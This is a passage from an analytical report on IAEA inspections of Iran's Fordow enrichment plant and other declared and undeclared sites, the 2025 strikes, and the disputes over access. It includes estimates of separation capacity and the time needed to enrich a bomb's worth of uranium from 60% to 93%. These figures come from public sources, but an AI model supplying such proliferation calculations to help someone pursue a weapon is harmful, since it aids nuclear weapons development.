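On 26 February inspectors sampled the cylinder that had been collecting the 60% product since November and found that its contents were still at no more than 60%. This limits how much of the 83.7% gas could have ended up there. In mid-February inspectors had verified about 19 kg of 60% gas at Fordow. If 2 kg of that had been at 83.7% and the rest at 60%, the average would have been about 62.5%, which a laboratory can easily distinguish from 60%. The test could not rule out that operators had filled a separate cylinder and taken it away.

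The agency therefore also looked at Iran's operating data. After several meetings in Tehran and at the plant between 22 February and 19 March, it compared Iran's account with its own measurements. On 30 March it wrote to Iran that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions "at that stage" (IAEA 2023). It had found no sign that Iran had collected uranium enriched above 60%. But it could not confirm that nobody had diverted material until after the annual inventory check, which inspectors completed in early May. The agency was still evaluating the results when it reported later that month.

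The phrase "not inconsistent" means only that the evidence did not contradict Iran's explanation. The start-up effect seen in 2012 and the absence of any stock above 60% make an accident plausible. However, a brief deliberate test of how high the cascades could enrich might have left the same particles, and the agency's published evidence cannot distinguish the two. It is much stronger evidence against the more alarming possibility that Iran was stockpiling near-weapon-grade uranium.

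### Faster production from December 2024

The news agency JNS reported that inspectors observed a change in production at Fordow on 25 November 2023, and that Iran then told them it had made the change three days earlier. Combined output of uranium enriched to 60% at Fordow and the Natanz pilot plant rose from about 3 kg a month to about 9 kg.

A year later, Iran briefly seemed ready to stop adding to its stock. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, discussed the possibility with Iranian officials in Tehran on 14 November 2024 and visited Fordow on the same trip. Two days after the talks, inspectors at Fordow verified that Iran had begun preparing to stop, according to the IAEA (2024).

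On 5 December Iran instead began feeding the two 60% cascades with uranium already enriched to 20% rather than 5%. This left much less separation work to do, so the same machines could produce far more. Davenport (2025), in *Iran Ramps Up Nuclear Program Ahead of Trump's Return*, reported that output at Fordow was expected to rise from 4.7 kg to 34 kg a month. She thought Iran wanted leverage before Donald Trump took office. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), published at the end of May, put actual output at over 34 kg a month.

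This time Iran gave notice, on 2 December. The agency asked it to delay the change until inspectors had worked out and introduced extra safeguards. In its reply to the agency's report, Iran argued that the change was not significant because the enrichment level, the number of cascades and their capacity had stayed the same. It added that the agency had withdrawn its request after hearing Iran's explanation, and that the two sides had reached a preliminary understanding on temporary measures.

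Iran was right about the machinery, but faster production means inspectors need to visit more often. On Holdren's assumptions, a bomb needs about 39 kg of uranium enriched to 60% as its starting material. At 4.7 kg a month, Fordow would have taken more than eight months to produce that much; at 34 kg a month, it took about five weeks. The agency wanted stronger checks "as a matter of urgency", and Iran agreed to them within a week, according to *Iran Accepts Tougher Oversight at Fordow Enrichment Plant, IAEA Reports* (Murphy, 2024). Iran International cited a Wall Street Journal reporter who had learned that inspections would become more frequent, but not daily, with a few more inspectors.

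The IAEA's May 2025 report also contains the last detailed description of the plant before the war. On 28 May inspectors found five IR-6 cascades in one wing, with up to 870 machines, enriching natural uranium to 5%. In the other wing, up to 1,044 older IR-1s were enriching 5% uranium to 20%, and up to 350 IR-6s were enriching 20% uranium to 60%. By then inspectors had verified all 432.3 kg of gas enriched to 60% that Fordow had produced since November 2022. It contained about 290 kg of uranium and made up nearly two-thirds of all the 60% material Iran had produced.

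Fordow still relied on stockpiled 20% uranium in early 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security had warned in December 2024 that Iran was turning the plant into a "one-stop shop" for weapon-grade uranium, because it could now perform every step from natural uranium upwards. But between 8 February and 16 May 2025, the cascades making 60% uranium there took in 560.3 kg of gas enriched to 20%, while the plant's IR-1 centrifuges made only 68 kg of it. Iran's national stock of 20% uranium fell from 606.8 kg to 274.5 kg over roughly the same period, and to 184.1 kg by 13 June. At that rate, the stock would have run out in about August.

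Iran's plans for Fordow would have eased the shortage. In a letter of 12 June, it told the agency that it intended to switch one wing from making 5% enriched uranium to making 20%, and to replace the IR-1s in the other wing with IR-6s. The agency asked for details the same day so that it could prepare its safeguards. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), published that September, inspectors had last entered Fordow on 10 June and found the same number of cascades operating as in May. They have not returned since the attacks began.

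### How long could misuse have gone unseen?

In January 2023 inspectors found the undeclared connection within five days. The swab results took up to four weeks, since inspectors took the samples on 22 January and Iran answered in writing on 20 February. If Iran's explanation is right, the particles may already have been two months old when inspectors collected them. Swabs make secret enrichment hard to deny afterwards, but inspectors must look at the pipes and check the seals and cylinders if they need to raise the alarm quickly.

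Whether five days is fast enough depends on how quickly the plant could make a bomb's worth of uranium. Iran's figures for the gas that passed through the two 60% cascades from 8 February to 16 May 2025 imply roughly 565 SWU of separation work in those 97 days, or about 6 SWU a year for each IR-6. Adding Holdren's figures for the IR-1s gives a capacity of about 8,300 SWU a year for the centrifuges operating at Fordow that May. The table compares this capacity with the 130 SWU that Holdren allows for the last step to one bomb's worth.

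| | January 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating IR-6 centrifuges | 332 | 1,220 |
| Operating IR-1 centrifuges | 1,044 | 1,044 |
| Approximate capacity, SWU a year | 2,900 | 8,300 |
| Time to enrich one bomb's worth from 60% to 93% | 16 days | 6 days |

These times assume that Iran had enough 60% uranium at the plant and had already rearranged every cascade for the purpose. If it had used only the two cascades that were making 60% uranium in May 2025, the work would have taken about three weeks. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* puts the time at "a matter of days", which evidently refers to the faster case.

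In January 2023, a five-day delay still left other states ample time to respond. Fordow had produced only about 13 kg of uranium at 60%, a third of what a bomb would need. Most of Iran's 60% stock was stored at Isfahan under the agency's seals and cameras, so Iran would have had to move it to Fordow and risk immediate discovery. By May 2025, the same delay could have used up nearly all the time other states had to respond before Iran had enough material for a bomb, though Iran would still have had to turn that material into a weapon.

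Daily visits would have restored some of that margin. The JCPOA had given inspectors daily access to Fordow on request, but Iran ended this in February 2021. Iran could also have barred inspectors once it began misusing the plant, but the refusal would have been a warning. The record at Fordow is good evidence that inspectors can detect the misuse of a declared underground plant. But as Iran installed better machines and accumulated more highly enriched uranium, inspectors could give much less warning.

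### What the inspections could not cover

After February 2021 the extra monitoring equipment introduced by the JCPOA kept recording, but Iran withheld the data. In June 2022, at Iran's request, the agency removed all of this equipment, including 27 cameras and an instrument that continuously measured enrichment at the main Natanz plant. The agency kept regular access to Fordow under the older safeguards agreement, and in 2023 it still had the 60% uranium stored at Isfahan under seals and camera surveillance.

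The worst gap is that the agency has been unable to verify since February 2021 how many centrifuges Iran makes or where it keeps them. Technicians reinstalled cameras at workshops in Isfahan in May 2023, but in May 2025 the agency still reported that it had last verified centrifuge manufacturing in February 2021. It reported that it could not restore its lost continuity of knowledge. In 2023 it had warned that it would be unable to rule out much higher production than it had previously seen.

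Iran also limited who could inspect and may have limited what they could discover. It barred several experienced inspectors, and in November 2024 it agreed only to consider accepting four others. Albright and colleagues highlighted the IAEA's finding that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask on upcoming visits. Knowing the questions in advance could help an operator prepare a false explanation, though it is less useful when inspectors are checking pipes and weighing cylinders.

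Inspectors at Fordow could count every machine in the halls and verify the 60% uranium the machines produced, but they could not tell how many more centrifuges Iran had built. At the output implied by the 2025 figures, 1,000 IR-6s in an undeclared hall could enrich a bomb's worth of uranium from 60% to 93% in about eight days. Inspectors would probably notice if Iran took the 60% uranium from a declared stock, but they would not know where it had gone.

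## What happened at sites that were never declared, or declared and never opened?

No public evidence shows that Iran has built a secret centrifuge hall. But the IAEA has concluded that Iran used or stored undeclared uranium at three other places, in ordinary buildings and a storage yard rather than tunnels. Since June 2025 the agency has been trying to enter the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant (IFEP), which Iran has declared but never opened. Iran has reportedly ignored the agency's requests about a new tunnel complex near Natanz, known as Pickaxe Mountain. The agency knows much less about these sites than it did about Fordow before the war, mainly because its inspectors got in late or not at all.

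### Four undeclared locations

In 2019 the agency began questioning Iran about four places that Iran had not declared. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a report requested by the Board and dated 31 May, gives the agency's fullest account of them. The table summarizes the findings.

| Location | What the IAEA thinks Iran did there | Demolition or clearing | Inspectors' visit | What inspectors found |
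|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Machined uranium metal for bomb experiments in 2003 | December 2003 to March 2004 | June 2004 | Levelled ground |
| Varamin | Processed uranium ore in a pilot plant, 1999 to 2003 | January to May 2004 | August or September 2020 | Particles of processed natural uranium |
| Marivan | Tested explosives for a bomb in 2003 | July 2019 to January 2021 | August or September 2020 | Particles of depleted uranium |
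| Turquzabad | Stored nuclear material or contaminated equipment, 2009 to 2018 | July 2018 to February 2019 | February 2019 | Particles of natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium |

The agency learned of Turquzabad in September 2018 from a public accusation that nuclear equipment was stored there. It could not confirm this at first, so it monitored the yard through commercial satellite images without approaching Iran. From early November, the images showed people scraping and landscaping the ground. The agency questioned Iran in January 2019, and inspectors took swabs on 22 February.

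The agency located Varamin and Marivan by comparing photographs taken on the ground with satellite images, and recognised Marivan partly by the shape of the mountains. It asked for access to both sites in January 2020. Iran refused, although it was provisionally applying the Additional Protocol, and agreed only when the Director General visited Tehran that August. Inspectors reached the two sites in August and September, seven to eight months after the request.

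Iran let inspectors into Lavisan-Shian faster, soon after the Institute for Science and International Security had published images of the site's demolition. By then, according to Albright and colleagues, Iran had cleared the ground so thoroughly that sampling was impossible, and it would not let inspectors examine the rubble it had hauled away.

At Fordow, inspectors arrived five weeks after Iran's first letter. A longer wait would probably have lost them less evidence there than at the undeclared sites, which were small enough to empty or demolish. A state cannot easily remove a mountain hall fitted out for 3,000 centrifuges. At Marivan, the demolition began right after the agency told Iran what the Turquzabad swabs contained. Inspectors could not enter a control bunker there in 2020, and satellite images later showed it was gone.

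### The missing uranium

The best physical evidence connects the Turquzabad yard to the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran. Scientists there made uranium metal in experiments between 1995 and 2000, which Iran did not declare until 2003. Almost all their uranium came from one foreign shipment, which contained a distinctive proportion of the isotope uranium-236.

In March 2022 Iran dissolved the leftover metal and waste at its conversion plant in Isfahan. Inspectors found more uranium in the tank than Iran had sent from the laboratory, but a lower proportion of uranium-236 than they expected. The tank must therefore have contained uranium from another source as well. Because the added uranium lacked the distinctive uranium-236, the agency could calculate the laboratory's share:

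laboratory's share of the uranium = uranium-236 fraction in the tank ÷ uranium-236 fraction in the laboratory's uranium

For example, if the tank had 90% of the expected uranium-236, 90% of its uranium came from the laboratory. The calculation showed that the laboratory had sent less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003. The waste had been under the agency's seals ever since, so the agency traced the shortfall to Iran's original declaration. Iran said the tank already held uranium from earlier work, which could explain the extra uranium in the tank but not the shortfall.

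Some of the natural uranium particles from Turquzabad had the same isotopic signature as the laboratory's uranium. The agency concluded that material or contaminated equipment from the laboratory had ended up in the yard. It has no explanation for other particles there, including some enriched to as much as 18%.

The agency estimates that Lavisan-Shian had about 10 kg of undeclared natural uranium metal, which contains far too little U-235 for a bomb. The agency was more concerned about what the metal was for. It concluded that Iran used some of it in neutron sources, devices that start the chain reaction in a weapon, and tested them with explosives at least twice in 2003. The agency cannot tell whether Iran used up the remaining uranium, mixed it with declared stocks or still has it.

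### Iran's answers

Iran denies that it needed to declare any of the four places. It says Turquzabad is an industrial district of warehouses and scrap dealers, where a tenant tidied the ground at the landlord's request. It says Varamin had produced sodium sulphate. At Marivan, according to Iran, the bunker had sheltered people disposing of old munitions, and scrap collectors had pulled down the abandoned buildings. Iran says a city authority cleared Lavisan-Shian for a road.

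Iran also objects that the agency relied on documents from Israel, its enemy, and reopened matters the Board had closed in 2015. The agency itself had classed the questions about Lavisan-Shian and Marivan as "no longer outstanding" because it had run out of ways to investigate them, though it explained that this did not mean "resolved".

The objection about Israel has some force for the photographs and documents, which outsiders cannot fully check, but less for the uranium, because the agency's inspectors collected those samples themselves. Iran attributes the particles at Turquzabad and Varamin to sabotage. On 28 May 2025 it presented the results of an intelligence investigation into a network of Iranians and foreigners that it suspected of planting the particles. The agency considered the claim unsubstantiated.

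Sabotage is possible but would have been difficult, because the culprits would have needed several kinds of uranium, including some with the signature of the laboratory's imported material. The agency asked whether security cameras at Turquzabad had recorded anything. Iran replied that it had installed them only after the accusation of September 2018. The agency says earlier photographs, some from Iranian media, show the cameras. Iran denies that any such photographs appeared in its media.

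### The finding of non-compliance and the report to the Security Council

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reported that 19 members voted in favour, three voted against (China, Russia and Burkina Faso) and 11 abstained.

In the resolution, the IAEA's Board based its finding of non-compliance narrowly on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities "at multiple undeclared locations". It regarded the original work as part of a programme Iran had run until the early 2000s. It separately found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. The Board mentioned Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium and its refusal to apply the modified Code 3.1, but not the depth of any site.

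The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. Diplomats quoted in Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* expected this to take a second resolution, as it had after an earlier finding in 2005. The Board took a little over four months to report Iran after the 2005 finding and fifteen months this time, with two rounds of war in between.

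The second vote came on 9 September 2026, with 23 members in favour, three against and eight abstaining. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The article dates the non-compliance finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to open the bombed plants. But the Board's resolution of that month, as published by the IAEA, cites the June 2025 finding about the undeclared locations, with the lack of access since the bombing as a further complaint.

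Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called the September resolution "dangerous and entirely counterproductive". Russia and China joined Iran in arguing that the report had no legal basis. Either can veto action by the UN Security Council, so the Council will probably do nothing in 2026. After the Board's report in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and later imposed sanctions.

### A declared plant that nobody has inspected

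Iran told the IAEA about IFEP on the day of the vote that found Iran in non-compliance. Alfapress, in *UN: Iran has violated nuclear obligations*, reported that Iran's Foreign Ministry responded to the vote by announcing a new enrichment plant in a "secure area". The agency asked for immediate access to IFEP, and Iran agreed. Inspectors planned to go on 13 June 2025, but Israel began bombing that day and the agency cancelled the visit.

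Iran has not disclosed when it decided to build the plant, but it agreed to a visit the next day, which suggests there was already something to inspect. If so, the notice was probably late under the modified Code 3.1, as it had been at Fordow. Under the original code, which Iran says applies, the notice could still have been on time if uranium was not due for another 180 days.

The agency returned to the subject in early 2026. The IAEA's February report describes an exchange of letters, which began with a request for reports on all the bombed facilities:

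- On 2 February, Iran wrote that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Removing the threats, it added, would create the conditions for more cooperation.
- On 3 February, the Director General replied that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of "perceived threats".
- On 6 February, the agency asked to examine IFEP's design information and visit the plant. It also asked to check the uranium in the Isfahan tunnels, where satellite images showed regular traffic at an entrance. Iran answered the same day that both places had been "subjected to illegal military attacks".
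- On 18 February, the agency offered to examine the design papers somewhere else, such as the AEOI's headquarters in Tehran, and then to visit the plant to confirm that it had come under attack.

Ten days after the last letter, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. In June the IAEA reported that it had received no information about any declared facility except the Bushehr power station. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) described the agency's next assessment, a confidential report of 13 November. Seventeen months after Iran declared IFEP, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that its location was still unknown.

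Iran's practical argument is weak for the design papers, because officials could show drawings in an office in Tehran even if damage has made a tunnel unsafe to enter. Iran also cites the attack on IFEP as a reason to refuse access, but the agency cannot confirm the attack without knowing where the plant is.

Iran's security argument is stronger. An attacker could use the exact location and layout of a plant, and Iran's fear of further attacks proved correct within the month. Iran also allowed some inspections. Of the 13 facilities that escaped the June 2025 bombing, it had opened all but one at least once by late February, and the exception was a power station in early construction. In September 2026 President Masoud Pezeshkian told Fox News that Iran was willing to accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement, so Iran was using access partly as leverage in negotiations.

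The uncertainty is serious because a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium may be nearby. The Director General said in March 2026 that he believed it was in the Isfahan tunnels. At the output implied by Fordow's 2025 figures, a single cascade of 174 IR-6 centrifuges could enrich one bomb's worth from 60% to 93% in about six weeks. There is no public evidence that Iran has installed even one cascade at IFEP, but the agency cannot rule it out.

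### Pickaxe Mountain

Inspectors know where Pickaxe Mountain is but not what Iran will use it for. Its tunnels lie 2 km south of the Natanz enrichment site. In 2020 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, announced that Iran had started building an underground hall near Natanz for assembling centrifuges. An explosion that many blamed on Israel had wrecked the previous workshop, which was above ground.

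The most detailed public study is *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. It combines ordinary photographs with six years of satellite radar, which works at night and through cloud. Hard surfaces such as buildings and graded roads look bright in radar images, while flat desert looks dark, so the analysts could compare successive images to see where the ground had changed.

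The analysts identified heavy construction from 2020 to April 2024, then a quieter period until January 2026. After that, there was more activity on the site's roads than at any earlier time. By July 2026 Iran had put new concrete on roads and around the tunnel entrances, and was removing excavated rock. The analysts inferred that the main work had probably moved from digging to fitting out the interior. Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026) also reported activity at the mountain that summer, while the bombed sites at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow showed little movement.

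On 17 June 2026, Iran promised the United States in a memorandum to keep its nuclear programme at the "current status quo", but work on the tunnels continued. Whether this broke the promise depends on whether the tunnels are part of the nuclear programme and whether continuing to build them counts as a change.

Israeli intelligence reportedly claimed that Iran had moved centrifuges and parts into the mountain in autumn 2025. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this. It doubted that the site was ready to enrich uranium, because construction was still under way and its analysts saw no extra security and no vehicles except construction traffic. These are reasonable signs that the site was unfinished, but they don't rule out centrifuges in storage.

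Even the depth is uncertain. Some estimates put it at 80 to 100 metres, based on the volume of rock Iran has removed. But CSIS pointed out that a tunnel produces about the same volume whether it runs upwards, downwards or level.

### Does Iran have to report it?

If Iran only assembles centrifuges at a site, modified Code 3.1 does not require it to report the site. The code covers new nuclear facilities, and a workshop without nuclear material is not one, as the IAEA accepted for Kalaye Electric in 2003. The Additional Protocol does cover centrifuge assembly, but Iran has not applied it since February 2021.

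Iran would have to report an enrichment plant under either version of the code, though at different times, because it would be a nuclear facility. The same applies to a plant for converting uranium into metal, another use that CSIS considered possible. Iran could also have started building an assembly hall in 2020 and later decided to install working cascades there. Under the modified code, its duty to report would then have begun with that decision, which satellite images could not show.

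The Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment-related work, though Iran considers the order void. The IAEA treats centrifuge manufacture and assembly as part of what it must check under that order, so an assembly hall could be legal under the safeguards agreement and still violate the Council's order.

In September 2025 Pezeshkian said, correctly, that satellite images could not establish what was happening at the mountain, and he called for inspectors to verify it. But Iran has reportedly never answered the agency's requests for information and access, so inspectors have not been able to check his government's explanation.

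Images of a newer site have not established what it is for. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reported that Iran was building rapidly near Behjatabad, about 62 km from both Pickaxe Mountain and the Isfahan nuclear site. Visible work began in December 2025, and Iran has since added a road, tunnels and the beginnings of a security fence. One analyst thought the tunnel entrances resembled those of Iranian missile bases, but that it was too early to be sure. Western governments had the same difficulty at Fordow, where they noticed the tunnels years before they agreed on what the site was for.

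### Comparing the sites

The table sets these cases beside Fordow as it was before the war.

| Site | Depth | Declared? | Does the IAEA know the location? | Access | IAEA conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow, to June 2025 | About 80 to 100 m | Yes, late | Yes | Regular, from October 2009 | Verified the declared uranium and reported specific breaches |
| Four undeclared locations | Mostly at ground level | No | Yes, after investigating | Late, after clearing had begun | Undeclared nuclear-related work, with some uranium still missing |
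| IFEP | Unknown, possibly in tunnels | Yes | Not exactly | None | Cannot establish its status or contents |
| Pickaxe Mountain | Perhaps 80 to 100 m | Announced publicly, but not declared as a nuclear facility | Yes | None | None published on its purpose |

How much the agency could establish about each site most closely matched how much access it had. The agency could verify the uranium at Fordow while inspectors visited regularly. Inspectors reached the undeclared locations late, and the agency could establish some of what had happened there but not where the uranium had gone. It had no access to IFEP or Pickaxe Mountain and could establish almost nothing about either.

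A site's depth was a poor guide to how much the IAEA knew about it. The agency knew most about Fordow, which is deep inside a mountain, while its non-compliance finding concerned places mostly at ground level. In its May 2025 report, the IAEA criticized Iran for declaring Fordow late but did not object to its depth. Declaring a site gives inspectors a legal right to routine visits, but it does not guarantee access, as IFEP shows. Knowing a site's location does not guarantee access either, since the agency has known where Pickaxe Mountain is for years without gaining access.

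Two other comparisons support this. Inspectors could also verify uranium at the Natanz pilot plant, which stood above ground. At Fordow, the agency could no longer verify the uranium once it lost access in June 2025, although the plant's depth, location and declared status had not changed.

Four cases cannot prove a general rule, especially when all come from one country and war disrupted access to at least one. Access and conclusions are also linked partly by definition, since inspectors can verify little that they cannot see. Governments may open the sites where they have least to hide, which would make access look more effective than it is. Depth may also matter indirectly, if it provokes attacks that give a government a reason to keep inspectors out. The table can include only sites that somebody has found, so it cannot show how often Iran or any other state has kept one secret.

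## What did the 2025 strikes do to Fordow and to its inspection?

The United States bombed Fordow on 22 June 2025 and almost certainly put the plant out of operation. Inspectors had last been inside twelve days earlier, and Iran has not let them back, so nobody outside Iran can be sure what is left in the halls. The IAEA has lost track of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, enough for more than ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

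### The attack

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June and destroyed the above-ground part of the Natanz pilot plant that day. Fordow was a harder target, and on 16 June IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board that the agency had seen no damage there.

Most estimates put Fordow's halls at least 80 metres below the surface. Israel's largest known bunker-busting bombs weigh a little over two tonnes and could not have reached them. The American GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator weighs about 13.6 tonnes and uses its weight and speed to bore into the ground before it explodes. It can get through about 60 metres of earth by the usual published estimate, and less in hard rock, so a single bomb would probably have stopped short of the halls. Only the United States has this bomb and the B-2 stealth bombers that carry it.

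American planners got around the problem by aiming at the ventilation shafts, which Iran had covered with concrete a few days before the raid. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, explained the method to reporters on 26 June. The Americans dropped six bombs at each of two shafts, one to break the concrete cap, four to fall down the shaft and explode inside, and one as a backup. In total, they dropped twelve bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. The raid took about 25 minutes. The day after the raid, Israel bombed the access routes to Fordow.

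The shafts were a weakness that deeper digging would not have removed, because people and machines underground need air. They also need electricity. In his statement of 16 June, Grossi reported no sign of a direct hit on the underground halls at Natanz, but warned that the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges there. (A day later the agency found signs of direct hits as well.)

### Conflicting damage assessments

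The first accounts of the damage differed widely, partly because some described Fordow and others the whole nuclear programme.

| Who made the assessment | Date in 2025 | Conclusion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump | 22 June | Enrichment sites "completely and totally obliterated" | Announced within hours of the raid |
| IAEA | 23 June | Very significant damage expected at Fordow | Satellite images of craters, and the fragility of centrifuges |
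| US Defense Intelligence Agency (leaked) | About 24 June | Programme delayed by a few months | Early intelligence, held with low confidence |
| CIA director | 25 June | Key sites destroyed and would take years to rebuild | New intelligence from a source he called reliable |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | Fordow inoperable | Not published |
| Pentagon | July | Programme delayed by about two years | Unpublished intelligence |
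| Iran | June and July | Damage "quite superficial" at first, later "serious" | Access to the site, but no published data |

The IAEA reasoned that violent shaking can wreck centrifuges even if the hall around them stays standing, because their rotors spin extremely fast and need near-perfect balance. But Grossi told the Board on 23 June that nobody could yet assess the damage underground.

The estimates of "a few months" and "two years" are closer than they look. Rebuilding a plant like Fordow could well take years, but Iran could make weapon-grade uranium much sooner if its 60% uranium and some centrifuges survived. A single cascade of IR-6s could enrich enough of that uranium for one bomb in about six weeks. Israeli intelligence reportedly also concluded that the strikes had damaged the sites without destroying the programme.

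Later evidence suggests that Fordow has stayed out of use. American officials told reporters in July 2025 that the strikes had mostly destroyed Fordow but not the other two sites. A year later, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* reported that satellite images showed no restoration work at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan. Such images cannot show whether any machines inside Fordow are still usable, but they make it unlikely that Iran has restarted the plant, which would need power, ventilation and open tunnels.

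The materials that survived elsewhere are a bigger concern. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, judged that the stock of 60% enriched uranium and some centrifuges had probably survived. The Arms Control Association reached a similar conclusion a year after the strikes in *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026), and found that the American and Israeli attacks of 2026 had changed little. In February 2026, Trump claimed that Iran was rebuilding its nuclear programme, which he had previously said was obliterated.

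### Was the attack lawful?

The IAEA's General Conference, in which all member states vote, passed resolutions in 1985 and 1990 against attacks on nuclear facilities. Under the resolutions, as the IAEA quoted them in September 2025, any armed attack on facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" violates the UN Charter, international law and the agency's Statute. Grossi cited them on the first day of the war and repeated that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility. The agency's report did not accuse Israel or the United States of breaking the law.

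The resolutions do not settle the matter, because General Conference resolutions of this kind are not binding and the attackers denied that Iran's enrichment was peaceful. The IAEA could not resolve that disagreement. Its inspectors had found no diversion of uranium from Fordow, but the Board had found on 12 June that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material somewhere.

The binding rule is the UN Charter's ban on the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission. Israel argued that it was stopping an imminent threat from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The United States told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence and had aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium.

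The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent and it has no other way to prevent it. Both conditions were doubtful in June 2025. American intelligence agencies were not convinced that Israel's information showed Iran moving closer to a bomb, and American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet on 15 June. Israel's best answer was that if it waited for proof that Iran had decided to build a bomb, it might be too late to stop it. That argument would let a state's capability justify an attack, a much wider exception than most states accept. The Arms Control Association calls the strikes illegal.

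The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's safeguarded reactor in 1981. It could not realistically condemn the 2025 strikes, because the United States took part in them and holds a veto.

### Did inspections help the attackers?

Iran suspects that information from inspections helped other states choose their targets. Its most specific complaint concerns Fordow. After an inspection on 14 May 2025, two inspectors took some pages of the plant's design questionnaire to Vienna instead of leaving them in the agency's office at the site. The agency returned the pages on 26 May and wrote to Iran the next day to express regret, less than three weeks before Israel attacked.

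In August 2025 Iran called this a breach of the safeguards agreement and stopped accepting the two inspectors. The agency acknowledged the mistake but thought the punishment unjustified. It said that the pages described part of the plant's interior but contained nothing that compromised security, and that nobody had breached confidentiality. Outsiders cannot check this account because the pages are not public.

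The attackers had little need of those few pages in May 2025. Western governments had found the tunnels years before any inspector entered them, and some states gave the IAEA a detailed and accurate description of the plant in 2009. The Institute for Science and International Security published tunnel drawings from the Tehran archive in 2019. According to Caine, an American officer began studying the site in 2009, and he and a colleague spent more than 15 years on it. They watched Iran dig the tunnels and examined the geology, building materials, and ventilation and electrical systems.

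Iran also weakens its case by saying that the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant (IFEP) was attacked. No inspector had ever visited the plant and the agency did not know exactly where it was, so if it was attacked, the attackers found it without the agency's help.

Iran's more general complaint, that inspection results can help an attacker, is harder to dismiss. The agency reports to its Board, which includes the United States. Its reports before the war gave the number and type of centrifuges in each wing of Fordow, and how much 60% uranium they were making. An attacker could use such figures to decide which plants mattered most, even if it already knew where they were. In a November 2026 statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Iran argued that it had no "solid guarantee" that inspection results reaching Washington would not lead to further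 attacks. It also pointed out that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme.

Any inspection system whose results go to a country's enemies carries this risk. The agency could reduce it by publishing less detail, but other governments would then have less reason to trust its conclusions.

### From withdrawal to the Cairo agreement

When the bombing began, the agency stopped its inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement. That day, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran must declare any movement of nuclear material out of a safeguarded site. By the end of June the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors.

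On 2 July President Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency until Iran's Supreme National Security Council found that certain conditions had been met. The law let Iran treat each inspection visit as a political decision. The agency maintained that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

Their negotiating positions that August were far apart:

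- Iran sent a draft "new Arrangement" on 14 August. The agency would have to request each inspection of an undamaged site separately. For bombed sites, Iran would send a report within a month of finalising the arrangement, and the two sides would then negotiate what happened next.
- The agency replied the next day that inspections must follow the existing agreement. It asked for special reports on the enriched uranium at the bombed sites and for updated design information. It also offered to adapt its inspection methods to Iran's security concerns.

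On 9 September, in Cairo, Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement on how to resume inspections. The IAEA reported that the agreement covered every declared facility and all nuclear material. Iran promised a report on the bombed sites "at the earliest possible time", but the agreement set no date for a visit to Fordow.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had meanwhile begun the process of restoring UN sanctions. They had offered to delay it if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran did not satisfy them, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran announced that the Cairo agreement was void but did not formally tell the agency.

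In practice Iran cooperated selectively. It pointed out in a letter of 11 November that the agency had carried out 11 inspections since the end of August, all at undamaged facilities. Iran still sent no report on Fordow or the other bombed sites. On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to urge Iran to comply fully and to account for its uranium. That day Iran told Grossi that the Cairo agreement was "terminated".

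The Western powers and Iran each had reason to blame the other. The Board was asking for things Iran already owed under its safeguards agreement. But Iran had begun to open undamaged sites, and the pressure gave it an opportunity to abandon the only agreed procedure for inspecting the damaged ones. Iran had taken no step towards opening the damaged sites in the ten weeks the procedure lasted, so the agency probably lost little at Fordow when it ended.

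### The war of 2026 and the memorandum

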